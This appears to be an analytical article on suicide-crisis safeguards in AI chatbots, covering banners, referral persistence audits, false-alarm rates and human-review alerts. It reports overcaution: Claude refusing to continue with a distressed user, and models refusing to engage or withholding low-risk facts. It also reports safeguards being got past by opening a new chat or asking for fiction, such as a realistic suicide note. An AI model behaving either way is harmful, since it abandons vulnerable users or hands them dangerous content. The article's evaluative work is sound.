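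Neither description lists worry about somebody else as a trigger. Anthropic mentions it only as a good reason to contact a helpline, whose staff can advise on how to approach a friend or relative. But a message about a suicidal brother shares many words with a message about oneself, so the classifier probably flags some of these too. This happened on Koko, an app whose users help one another with stressful situations. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, report that Koko flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis in 2017, and that 264 of them, one in six, said they had written about another person. The banner can still help these users, because a 988 counsellor can add the person at risk to a worried friend's call.

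The banner offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call, or services in the user's country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. The app selects helplines by location, so it offers 988 in the United States and Canada, the Samaritans in Britain and Life Link in Japan.

Users can dismiss the banner, and their account is not affected by whether they use it. Once it has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support nobody needs than miss a person who could use it, which suggests a low threshold for showing the banner. That preference is reasonable for a notice so easy to close, though people who often see it unnecessarily may stop reading it.

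The banner refers users to a helpline but falls well short of a warm handoff. Anthropic sends the helpline nothing from the conversation, not even the fact that the person uses Claude. This protects the user's privacy, but the counsellor starts with no information. Someone who has just spent an hour explaining themselves to Claude has to begin again with a stranger, possibly after a wait.

### The safety plan made with Koko

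Anthropic has since added a second kind of help, a digital safety plan provided by Koko, which is now a nonprofit. According to Closegap, which is bringing Koko's short exercises into schools, Koko grew out of co-founder Rob Morris's doctoral work at the MIT Media Lab and reaches young people through platforms such as TikTok, Tumblr and Snapchat.

The plan takes about five minutes, and Koko guides the user through it one step at a time. The tool is free and anonymous, needs no account and comes in nine languages. Koko does not see any of the Claude conversation.

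This gives Claude something to offer a person who refuses to talk to anybody. It could also help people while they wait for a counsellor, which can take a long time when they text the 988 Lifeline. But someone who makes a plan alone has no counsellor to notice when the danger comes and fit the plan to that. Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier, and directs anyone in crisis now to a helpline or the emergency services.

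The evidence for such tools is still thin. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* concluded that very brief exercises on social platforms are an acceptable and promising way to support teenagers who lack other help. This is encouraging for short online exercises in general, but it provides little evidence about whether a safety plan made in five minutes keeps anyone safe.

### What the model's own referral can and can't do

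Anthropic also trains Claude to point people towards helplines, professionals, friends and family in its replies, and repeats guidance on sensitive conversations in the system prompt. ThroughLine advised on this training. One aim was for Claude to respond with some nuance rather than refuse to engage.

A referral written by the model can fit the conversation. If the user mentioned a sister earlier, Claude can suggest calling her, which a banner cannot do. But the model often doesn't know where the user is, and its knowledge of helplines may be out of date. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test conversation in which Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for both the United States and Britain, plus a website for finding help elsewhere. ThroughLine's directory solves both problems. When a number changes, ThroughLine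 can update it there without anyone retraining a model.

It also helps to have both kinds of referral because one can work when the other fails. A separate classifier may still detect a crisis when Claude has drifted along with a user's hopelessness over a long chat, and Claude may pick up an indirect hint that the classifier misses. Companies that build products on Claude through the API can't count on having the banner, so their users may depend on the model alone.

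### Anthropic's test results

The December 2025 post gives results for the model's replies but none for the banner. It reports neither how many crises the classifier catches, nor how many of its flags are wrong, nor how many people click. The results for the replies were these:

| Test of Claude's replies | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
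| Refusals of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate replies in conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Appropriate replies when continuing a real chat begun by an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The single-message tests hardly distinguish the models. Many of them probably test whether Claude withholds dangerous information, since Anthropic's example is a user in crisis who asks about ways to self-harm. The multi-turn tests are more informative. They check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, avoids refusing or revealing too much, and provides resources "without being overbearing". Under that last standard, Claude could lose marks for pressing a helpline on someone who has declined it.

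For the bottom row, Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button, and had a newer model continue them from the middle. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Of the tests, this one is closest to the long chats in which safeguards weaken. The improvement from 36% to 91% is large, but Opus 4.5 still failed to put things right in about one in eleven of these conversations.

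Later models have not improved steadily. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. The system prompt again helped. These results cover all kinds of harmful requests, so they may not hold for suicide and self-harm.

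Anthropic can fix a fault within days of finding it by changing the system prompt, but the fix covers only its own app. A company that builds on the same model has to write its own instructions, and may not know that the model needs them. Results for one model also don't carry over to the next, as the regressions in June show, and Anthropic has already released another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its system card in November.

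### Common Sense Media's tests in the app

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Claude as the public uses it, with its system prompt and banner. From January to 25 February 2026, testers used the app and website through accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude is for adults only, so the testers gave false ages to get in, as a teenager would.

The testers rated the crisis response "strong and consistent". When they hinted at self-harm or suicide, Claude offered crisis resources, and a banner let them call or text 988 without leaving the app. Claude kept pointing to outside help when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. When one tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help, Claude named the situation plainly and the banner appeared again, so it does not seem to be limited to talk of suicide.

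In that conversation, Claude also made clear that it would not continue. Common Sense Media counted this as a strength, but given what Ni and Yang suspect about sudden refusals, it may have left a frightened person with nobody to talk to. Refusing to continue is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that Claude should remain supportive in a crisis.

The protection often disappeared when the testers opened a new chat. Claude refused to give dangerous information to some testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking, then gave it to them in a new chat, even with its memory feature switched on. OpenAI's safety summaries address the same weakness in ChatGPT.

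Fiction was another way around the safeguards. Claude wrote a realistic suicide note when asked for one for a story. In such cases the banner may be the only safeguard left, so it matters that the classifier also looks for fiction. Common Sense Media also objected that Claude asks follow-up questions in most exchanges. It argued that a sensitive mental health conversation should aim to get the person to real-world care quickly. It rated the overall risk as moderate and advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

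### Whether people use the number

A banner doesn't help a person who closes it and never calls. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call a crisis line when its details appear beside their online searches about suicide. They add that efforts to encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to accept help, which psychologists call help negation.

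Many social media platforms automatically show a hotline when someone searches for or posts about suicide, but Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that little research had examined whether young people use it. Jaroszewski and colleagues had made a similar point in 2019.

Jaroszewski and colleagues measured it in a randomised trial on Koko. In August and September 2017, 39,450 people signed up, and the software randomly assigned each to the old or new version of the app. The trial covered the 1,580 whose posts suggested a possible crisis, of whom 775 had the new version and 805 the old one. A classifier identified these posts, and three trained moderators reviewed uncertain cases, usually within two minutes.

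Everyone in the trial saw a list of crisis services for their country and type of problem. Those given the old version then carried on using the app. Those given the new version were also asked to say honestly how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% chose "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common doubts and could tap one to read a short reply. Of those who had said they were unlikely to use the services and later answered the follow-up, 53.1% just wanted to chat, 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals, and 13.7% had no phone.

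Koko told people who feared the police that active rescue happens in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure is roughly right for rescue without consent, averaged over all calls to the Lifeline. But the chance is far higher for a caller at imminent risk, according to the Lifeline's own data. Leaving this out may persuade more people to call, but it would mislead those at imminent risk, who have the most reason to ask.

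Some hours later, Koko asked everybody whether they had tried any of the services:

| Share who reported trying a crisis service | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 652 people who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Among all 1,580, counting those who did not answer as not having tried | 16.1% | 20.5% |

On the stricter count, one more person tried a crisis service for every 23 who had the new version. The gain was modest, but it took only a question and a few sentences of text, which an AI company could add to a banner at almost no cost. Anthropic has already answered several such doubts, about money, confidentiality, waiting times and nervousness, but the answers are on the help page, where a person in crisis has to look for them.

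The trial has weaknesses. Nearly 59% of the participants never answered the follow-up, and those at high risk may have been less likely to answer. Morris, who co-wrote the paper, had co-founded Koko, which was a for-profit company at the time. The trial also relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, some of which are puzzling. Among respondents who had told Koko that the flag was a mistake and they were not in crisis, 40.7% still reported trying a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had been in crisis after all. Some may also have counted opening a service's web page as trying it.

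It is unclear which part of the new version worked. People were no more likely to seek help after reading about one doubt than another, and reading about more doubts made no difference. Being asked "how likely are you?" may have been enough to make some people reconsider.

Of those who answered, 18.5% in the new-version group and 14.4% in the old-version group had used Crisis Text Line, while about 5% in each group had used a suicide hotline. People who are already typing seem to prefer a service they can type to, so a banner should probably list texting and web chat before the phone number in countries that have them.

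### What chatbots do when the user declines

Most people on Koko were unlikely to take up a referral, so what an assistant does after someone declines may matter as much as the referral itself. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested this in 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

Two clinical psychologists adapted 15 opening messages from the Columbia scale, five each expressing passive ideation, active ideation and intent. As soon as the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined ("No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you"). If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again in different words, up to ten times. After the first reply without a referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to talk about something else and sent ten messages about medieval history.

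The chatbot's persistence is the number of refusals, from 0 to 10, after which it was still recommending help. A language model judged whether each reply contained a referral. The standard was generous, counting even a passing mention that 988 is always there or advice to stay near another person.

The chatbots behaved almost identically at the start. In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply contained a referral, nearly always to a specific service, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. After the first refusal they diverged sharply. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, with an average of 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, with 0.01. Nearly half of the chatbots (eight) gave up at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. These are some of the results:

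| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety, after a refusal | Asked what stood in the way, after a refusal | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
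| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

The first and last columns show shares of conversations, and the middle two show shares of replies. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral at once and the user never had to insist, so its middle figures are based on little more than one reply per conversation.

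Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked why the user was refusing it. This count excludes replies that guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for instance by mentioning that the helpline is free and confidential. Guessing is better than nothing, but hearing that the call is free does little for someone who is afraid of the police.

The severity of the opening message made less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, chatbots kept referring users through 3.01 refusals when the opening message expressed passive ideation and 4.27 when it stated intent. Severity made a clearer difference after the user changed the subject, with chatbots returning to the referral in 40.0% of conversations that began with passive ideation and 68.4% of those that began with intent.

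Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less every time. Nearly all of the decline was in OpenAI's two lines, GPT Sol and GPT Luna, where persistence fell by about half. The two Claude lines were already close to zero. Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 to 9.33, and much of that drop came from the newer version sometimes returning a blank reply. The audit can't show whether OpenAI meant to make its models less insistent.

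The chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. If a person says they have nobody else to talk to, a reply that offers the chatbot as their support could deepen their isolation. But this was the least reliable measure. When four language models labelled the same 200 replies, one marked 35.0% of them as having this framing, and another marked 14.5% of those it managed to label. The audit relied on the model with the highest count.

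The audit tested the models through an API, without the companies' system prompts or banners. The Claude app has both, which may explain why Claude held firm when Common Sense Media's testers pushed back but gave way at once in the audit, although the two also tested different versions of Claude. The audit's results are closest to what other companies get when they build on these models with few instructions of their own.

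### Giving up too soon, or taking no for an answer

Claude and similar chatbots arguably give up on referral too soon. People in a suicidal crisis often refuse help at first, and the refusal can be part of the crisis. Gatekeepers trained in QPR try to persuade the person before referring them, and a chatbot that drops the subject after one "no thanks" skips that step. It may also become a substitute for the people it was supposed to refer the user to, and it can't go to the user in person if things get worse.

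On the other reading, Claude respects the user's decision and continues to help in other ways. The user has seen the number and doesn't need to hear it repeatedly. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral after nearly every refusal but asked about safety in only 2.0% of those replies, so it would rarely have found out if the danger had grown. Someone who gets the same advice whatever they write may well close the app, and then no one can ask about their safety. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety and offered to keep talking every time. It also brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations after the user had moved on to medieval history, so it seems to have been waiting for a better moment rather than giving up.

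How hard a chatbot should press a user to call a helpline depends mostly on whether pressing gets more people to call and whether it drives others away. The audit measured neither effect because no real people took part, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. DistressBench can't answer the question either, because it penalizes a reply for not repeating a helpline the model has already named, regardless of how the repetition would affect the user.

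There is a good case for respecting a refusal when someone wishes to be dead but has no thought of acting. The case is much weaker when someone says they will kill themselves today. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01 over 150 conversations, which means it kept referring after a refusal in at most two of them. Fifty of the conversations had opened with a statement of intent, and in at least 48 of those it answered the first "no thanks" without even a passing mention of anyone else. A 988 counsellor would treat the refusal as something to talk about and keep looking for some form of help the person could accept.

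A chatbot can keep recommending a helpline and still pay attention to the user. GPT-5.6 Luna kept referring users through an average of 8.17 refusals and still asked about safety in 97.0% of its replies. Its main omission, shared with the other chatbots, was that it hardly ever asked what was holding the user back. Asking "what worries you about calling?" takes the refusal seriously and gives the person a chance to reconsider, and the Koko trial is at least modest evidence that such an exchange helps.

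In the app, the banner can't fully make up for a model that has stopped referring, because it doesn't reappear for about two hours after it is first shown. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts, sees the banner, declines Claude's suggestion of a helpline and then becomes more desperate over the next hour. If Claude behaves in the app as it did in the audit, the user may not be shown a helpline again during that hour, either by the banner or by Claude. Anthropic could close this gap by letting the banner return early when the classifier detects that the danger has grown.

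An AI company could also test what works after a user first refuses a referral. Koko routinely assigned people at random to different versions, and an AI company could do the same to compare repeating the referral with asking about the user's doubts, provided that both groups can still see the helpline. Koko's users had agreed to research only by accepting its terms and conditions, which Jaroszewski and colleagues treat as an open ethical question. A company that ran such a trial on people in crisis should ask for consent more plainly and at a calmer moment.

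## False alarms and reviewer workload: the audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Anthropic has not published how often its crisis banner appears to people who don't need it. Better figures exist for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash for suicidal thoughts and self-injury that its safeguards had missed.

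Four of the six authors, including the first, work for the company that makes Ash. The transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the audit. But Stamatis and colleagues describe the failures they found and give enough counts for readers to redo most of the calculations.

### Ash's two layers

Slingshot trained the model that writes Ash's replies to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-injury and, when the risk is high enough, to point the user to the 988 Lifeline or a local equivalent. A separate classifier reads only the user's messages. It starts with a fast filter tuned to miss as little as possible, and a slower language model then checks whatever the filter flags. If that check confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

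The banner doesn't interrupt the conversation. Someone who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see it while Ash keeps talking with them about what happened, so a false alarm burdens that person very little.

### Six transcripts for every confirmed case

Stamatis and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model, which they call the judge, assessed each session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The researchers set aside the flagged sessions that Ash's own classifier had already caught. Two psychologists read each remaining flagged session and recorded whether the risk was real and whether Ash had offered crisis resources. A third psychologist settled disagreements.

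| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags needed, out of four runs | 1 | 3 |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, sessions the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Sessions the psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Sessions with confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed sessions without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In September the psychologists read about six sessions for each one they confirmed. They could not sustain that many false positives, so for December Stamatis and colleagues required three flags instead of one. The psychologists then read about two sessions for each confirmed case. The stricter rule affected only which sessions they read, not when Ash shows its banner.

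A stricter rule can miss people, but there is some evidence that this one missed little. None of the 318 September sessions with only one or two flags was one in which Ash failed to offer help. All three such failures had three or four flags, so the December rule would have caught them too.

In August 2025, OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds in the opposite direction because its classifiers had underestimated how severe some content was. A company will want more flags after its safeguards fail and fewer when its reviewers are overwhelmed, but changing the threshold doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing users in crisis from those who aren't.

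The audit also shows why Ash needs both layers. Among the sessions the judge flagged, the classifier missed 80 that the psychologists confirmed as genuine. It caught 456 others, and even if all of those were genuine, it missed at least 15% of the genuine sessions the judge flagged. The conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions. One user had told Ash about a private code of symbols and colours for suicidal thoughts and their urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the session, but the model recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

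### The three conversations without a helpline

All three failures involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but did not recommend the 988 hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning any resources. The user left feedback that the urge had passed. Ash had given that user resources a week earlier and did so again three days later.

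A therapist might well call that last conversation a success. The audit measures whether Ash named a resource, which is easy to count, and not whether the person was safer afterwards. For the same reason, we can't assume that the people in the 77 sessions that passed were safer.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 sessions that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 264 of those 800, so Ash could not have failed in them. Among the 80 confirmed sessions that the classifier had missed, the failure rate was 3.8%.

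### What 600 random conversations add

Reviewing only the conversations the judge flagged would not reveal the cases it missed, so Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and had clinicians read them without knowing the judge's decisions. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six conversations. Under the December rule, the judge had flagged all six, plus five of the other 594.

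The judge's sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 54.5% (six out of 11). Because there were only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge might miss almost half of such conversations. The interval for the positive predictive value is also wide, at about 23% to 83%.

Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that it fails to do so in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations in the sample called for crisis resources, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed in half of those.

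These figures also describe the judge, not the classifier that runs during chats. The judge can read a finished session four times, whereas the classifier has to react before the user leaves. Stamatis and colleagues do not report the classifier's sensitivity or how many of its banners are mistaken, because the psychologists never read the sessions it had flagged.

### The same error rates among a million users

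Conversations about suicide are probably more common on Ash than on a general assistant, and this has a large effect on how many flags are right. The share follows from the error rates and from the prevalence, which is how common crises are:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

OpenAI reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of a million users were in crisis, that would be 1,500 people, and the judge, with its sensitivity of 100%, would flag them all. It would also wrongly flag five in every 594 of the other 998,500 users, or about 8,400 people. Only about 15% of the roughly 9,900 flags would be right, compared with more than half on Ash, even though the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

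The example is only illustrative, since the error rates might be quite different on ChatGPT. The specificity could be higher there, because someone asking for help with a spreadsheet is easier to rule out than someone who has come to a mental health app to talk about despair. Novelists and nurses, who are probably rarer on Ash, could lower it. Even within the original sample's interval for specificity, the share of flags that are right would range from about 7% at the bottom (98.1%) to about a third at the top (99.7%).

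There are two further mismatches. The clinicians looked for any suicidal thoughts or self-injury, while OpenAI's share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI also counts users over a week, while the judge's error rates are for single conversations. A person with 20 harmless conversations in a week gives the software 20 chances to raise a false alarm, so a real system with these error rates could do much worse than 15%.

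### When to act on a flag

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Suppose a flagged user is in crisis with probability p. Acting on the flag has a benefit B if they are, and a cost C if they are not. The average gain from acting is then pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words when

p > C / (B + C)

If acting in a real crisis does as much good as acting on a false alarm does harm, the company should act when a crisis is more likely than not. If the good is 99 times the harm, a probability just above 1% is enough.

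The values below, in arbitrary units, are invented to show how the rule works. They are based on the assumptions that a banner achieves little on average because most people don't call, and that a police visit can interrupt an attempt but can also seriously harm someone who was never in danger.

| Action | Invented cost of a false alarm (C) | Invented benefit in a true crisis (B) | Act if p is above | If p is 15% | If p is 55% |
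|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | 1 | 49 | 2% | Show it | Show it |
| Alert to a relative | 50 | 150 | 25% | Don't send it | Send it |
| Police visit | 900 | 600 | 60% | Don't request it | Don't request it |

Given these values, the same classifier is accurate enough to trigger a banner but not nearly accurate enough to trigger a police visit. A company therefore shouldn't use a single threshold for "crisis". It could show the banner on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before it contacts anyone.

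The results depend heavily on the assumed values. If the benefit of alerting a relative were 300 instead of 150, the threshold would fall to about 14%, and the alert would be just worth sending at 15%. Nobody has measured these benefits and harms for a chatbot, so the rule can't settle how a company should act. But it helps people who disagree about alerts see whether they disagree about the harm of a false alarm, the benefit of an alert, or how often the flags are right.

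The probability also has to be specific to the user. An average of 15% may combine a few people who have described a plan for tonight with many who quoted a song lyric. B should include only what the action adds. If the user is already talking to a 988 counsellor, alerting their sister adds less. If the user is afraid of the relative who would be alerted, B may be negative, in which case no probability would justify the alert.

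The best response to an uncertain flag is often to ask the user about suicide. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not give people suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. If this also holds for a chatbot, asking a user who is not suicidal does little harm, and the answer can greatly raise or lower the estimated risk. Asking works less well with users who expect a "yes" to bring the police, since they have a reason to say no.

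A second check can also help. Suppose a person or a slower model reviewed the 9,900 flags in the example and kept 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That would leave 1,350 true flags and about 420 false ones, so 76% of the remaining flags would be correct, above even the invented threshold for a police visit. But 150 people in crisis would lose their flag, so the company should keep showing them the banner even if it takes no stronger action.

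### What mistaken flags cost users

A mistaken banner is a minor annoyance for many people, but it upsets others. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that hotline messages interrupt clearly autobiographical writing and cause distress and anger. This is one person's account, but others who write about a difficult past will probably recognize the problem.

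Axios' *Study* (2026) describes why exempting creative writing would be risky. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal crisis, psychosis or mania. Most models were too willing to help with suicide-related stories and farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

Withholding information hurts researchers and students more than adding a banner does. Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash's model on 30 questions about suicide, each asked 100 times. On the four questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as the average age of people who die by suicide, Ash gave a direct answer 5% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models tested always gave one. An app for emotional support can reasonably ask why the user wants to know, but a general assistant that did the same would be little use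 to a public health student researching suicide.

People grieving after a suicide are perhaps the hardest group to respond to well. They may write about the death in much the same words as someone at risk, and may want to talk about the person they lost without causing concern about themselves. But losing someone to suicide also raises a person's own risk, so a company can't simply exempt them. Ash shows the banner and lets the conversation continue, which seems about right for them.

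Misreading a user can also damage their trust. One man told Tang and colleagues that when he mentioned to the chatbot that he felt more tired after a drink as he got older, it answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what "they" would use his information for. The chatbot's reply was not a crisis flag, but a mistaken flag would give him more reason to wonder.

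A flag can also make the reply worse for someone who really is at risk. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, several of them small, on posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the models rarely refused to engage, but Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the set of posts. Telling the models what the post was about made them engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. So a classifier that passes a label to the model may achieve little unless the company also tells the model how to respond.

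### Notice fatigue and lost disclosures

The decision rule treats each false alarm as a separate harm to one user, but in practice the harm extends to later alerts. Someone who has closed ten unnecessary banners may close the eleventh without reading it, even if they need it that night. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* that few people use crisis hotlines when a notice presents them out of context. That is consistent with notice fatigue but doesn't prove it, since people also ignore the first notice they see. A company could test for fatigue by comparing how often people open the banner the first time they see it and the tenth.

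Alerts could also have the more serious effect of discouraging users from disclosing anything. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide prevention website, predicts that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it notified the police, hotline staff or other people. If so, even a correct alert may harm other users in this way. The rule leaves out this harm, and including it would raise the threshold.

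Some evidence suggests that the people most at risk would object most to escalation. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to an AI chatbot for support. The more severe their problems, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis. Most were already receiving clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others, and an alert to a relative would place that burden on the relative.

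Alerts may still be justified despite those preferences, because people in a suicidal crisis often wrongly believe that they are a burden, and a relative might be very glad to know. But companies would probably be wrong to assume that users in the greatest danger will welcome an alert.

### How much reviewers can read

The September audit sent 276 sessions to the psychologists, which was already too many, even though the conversations had ended long before and nobody was waiting for a decision. In the example of a million users, reviewers would get about 9,900 flags a week. Assuming five minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 825 hours, or the full working week of about 20 people. For the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025, it would take more than 16,000 reviewers.

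Companies are unlikely to hire that many trained readers, so they have to send reviewers fewer flags. A company can do this sensibly, by letting the software handle banners and reserving human review for signs of intent. Or it can raise the threshold until the team can cope, as Stamatis and colleagues did for December. The size of the team then determines who gets help, regardless of the benefits and drawbacks of reviewing more conversations. The auditors at least had the September data to check what they would miss. A company that has used a high threshold from the start has no such comparison unless it also reads a random sample of unflagged conversations.

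Overloading reviewers can also harm users who are in crisis. If only 15% of flags are correct, a reviewer reads six or seven conversations for each person in crisis, and that person may wait a long time in the queue. Reviewers must quickly decide whether strangers are about to die, and they usually don't learn what happened to them. A tired reviewer is more likely to dismiss a true case after a long run of false ones.

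Recognising suicidal thoughts in a transcript seems manageable for trained people with enough time. The psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 97% of the sessions they read, compared with 71% to 77% agreement among the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies. The difference is probably because it is easier to recognise suicidal thoughts than to agree on the best response to them.

A company with only a few clinicians can have them check the software instead of individual users. The psychologists read 344 of the 20,000 sessions and learned which kinds of message the classifier missed. Their review could improve the safeguards for later Ash users, but it came too late to help the people in those transcripts. To help someone the same night, a company needs reviewers who are on duty when the flag comes in and are allowed to act on it.

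## Human review and alerts: ChatGPT's Trusted Contact and parental notifications

OpenAI reviewers read some flagged ChatGPT conversations while the user may still be in danger. If they think the danger is serious, the company alerts one person. For an adult, this is someone the user named in advance, and for a teenager, it is a linked parent or guardian.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact for adults on 7 May 2026. The user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings and must give that person's email address, and ideally a phone number, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. They don't need a ChatGPT account. The feature works only with personal accounts, so it does not cover a student using a university account.

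When an automated system detects talk of suicide that may signal a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their trusted contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person themselves, and suggests ways to start the conversation. "A small team of specially trained people" then reviews the situation. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour.

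The message is vague. It tells the contact that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asks them to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The contact can open further details, which explain that the user discussed suicide but include nothing the user wrote.

Unlike a referral, the alert doesn't require a desperate person to find the energy to call someone. But it is not a warm handoff, because the contact never joins the conversation and may be asleep when the message arrives. An hour is a long time for someone who intends to act that night, and far longer than the average wait for callers to the 988 Lifeline. OpenAI advises users not to rely on the feature alone, and ChatGPT still suggests helplines.

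It is unclear whether non-suicidal self-injury can lead to an alert. In May, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide.

### Parental notifications

Trusted Contact grew out of a system for teenagers that OpenAI launched in September 2025. A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager receives an alert if reviewers see a serious concern. OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the launch post on the company's Indonesian site, acknowledges that some alerts will be false alarms, which OpenAI considers better than staying silent.

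The company has since widened the list of triggers. In July 2026 it added bans for violent activity, and in August OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the current rules, which differ from those for adults in several ways:

| | Trusted Contact | Parental notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults with a personal account | Teenagers and a linked parent or guardian |
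| How it starts | The user invites one adult, who must accept | Either side invites the other, who must accept |
| What can lead to an alert | Talk of suicide | Self-harm, disordered eating, or loss of the account over violence |
| Warning to the user before an alert | Yes | OpenAI describes none |
| Human review | Always | Always for self-harm and disordered eating |
| What the other person learns | That suicide came up in a potentially worrying way | The type of concern, and any action against the account |
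| Who can end the arrangement | Either side | Either side, but the parent hears about it if the teenager does |

The most important difference is that teenagers aren't warned before the alert goes out. An adult has a chance to call the contact first, while a teenager may not learn of the alert until a parent brings it up.

### Finding the feature

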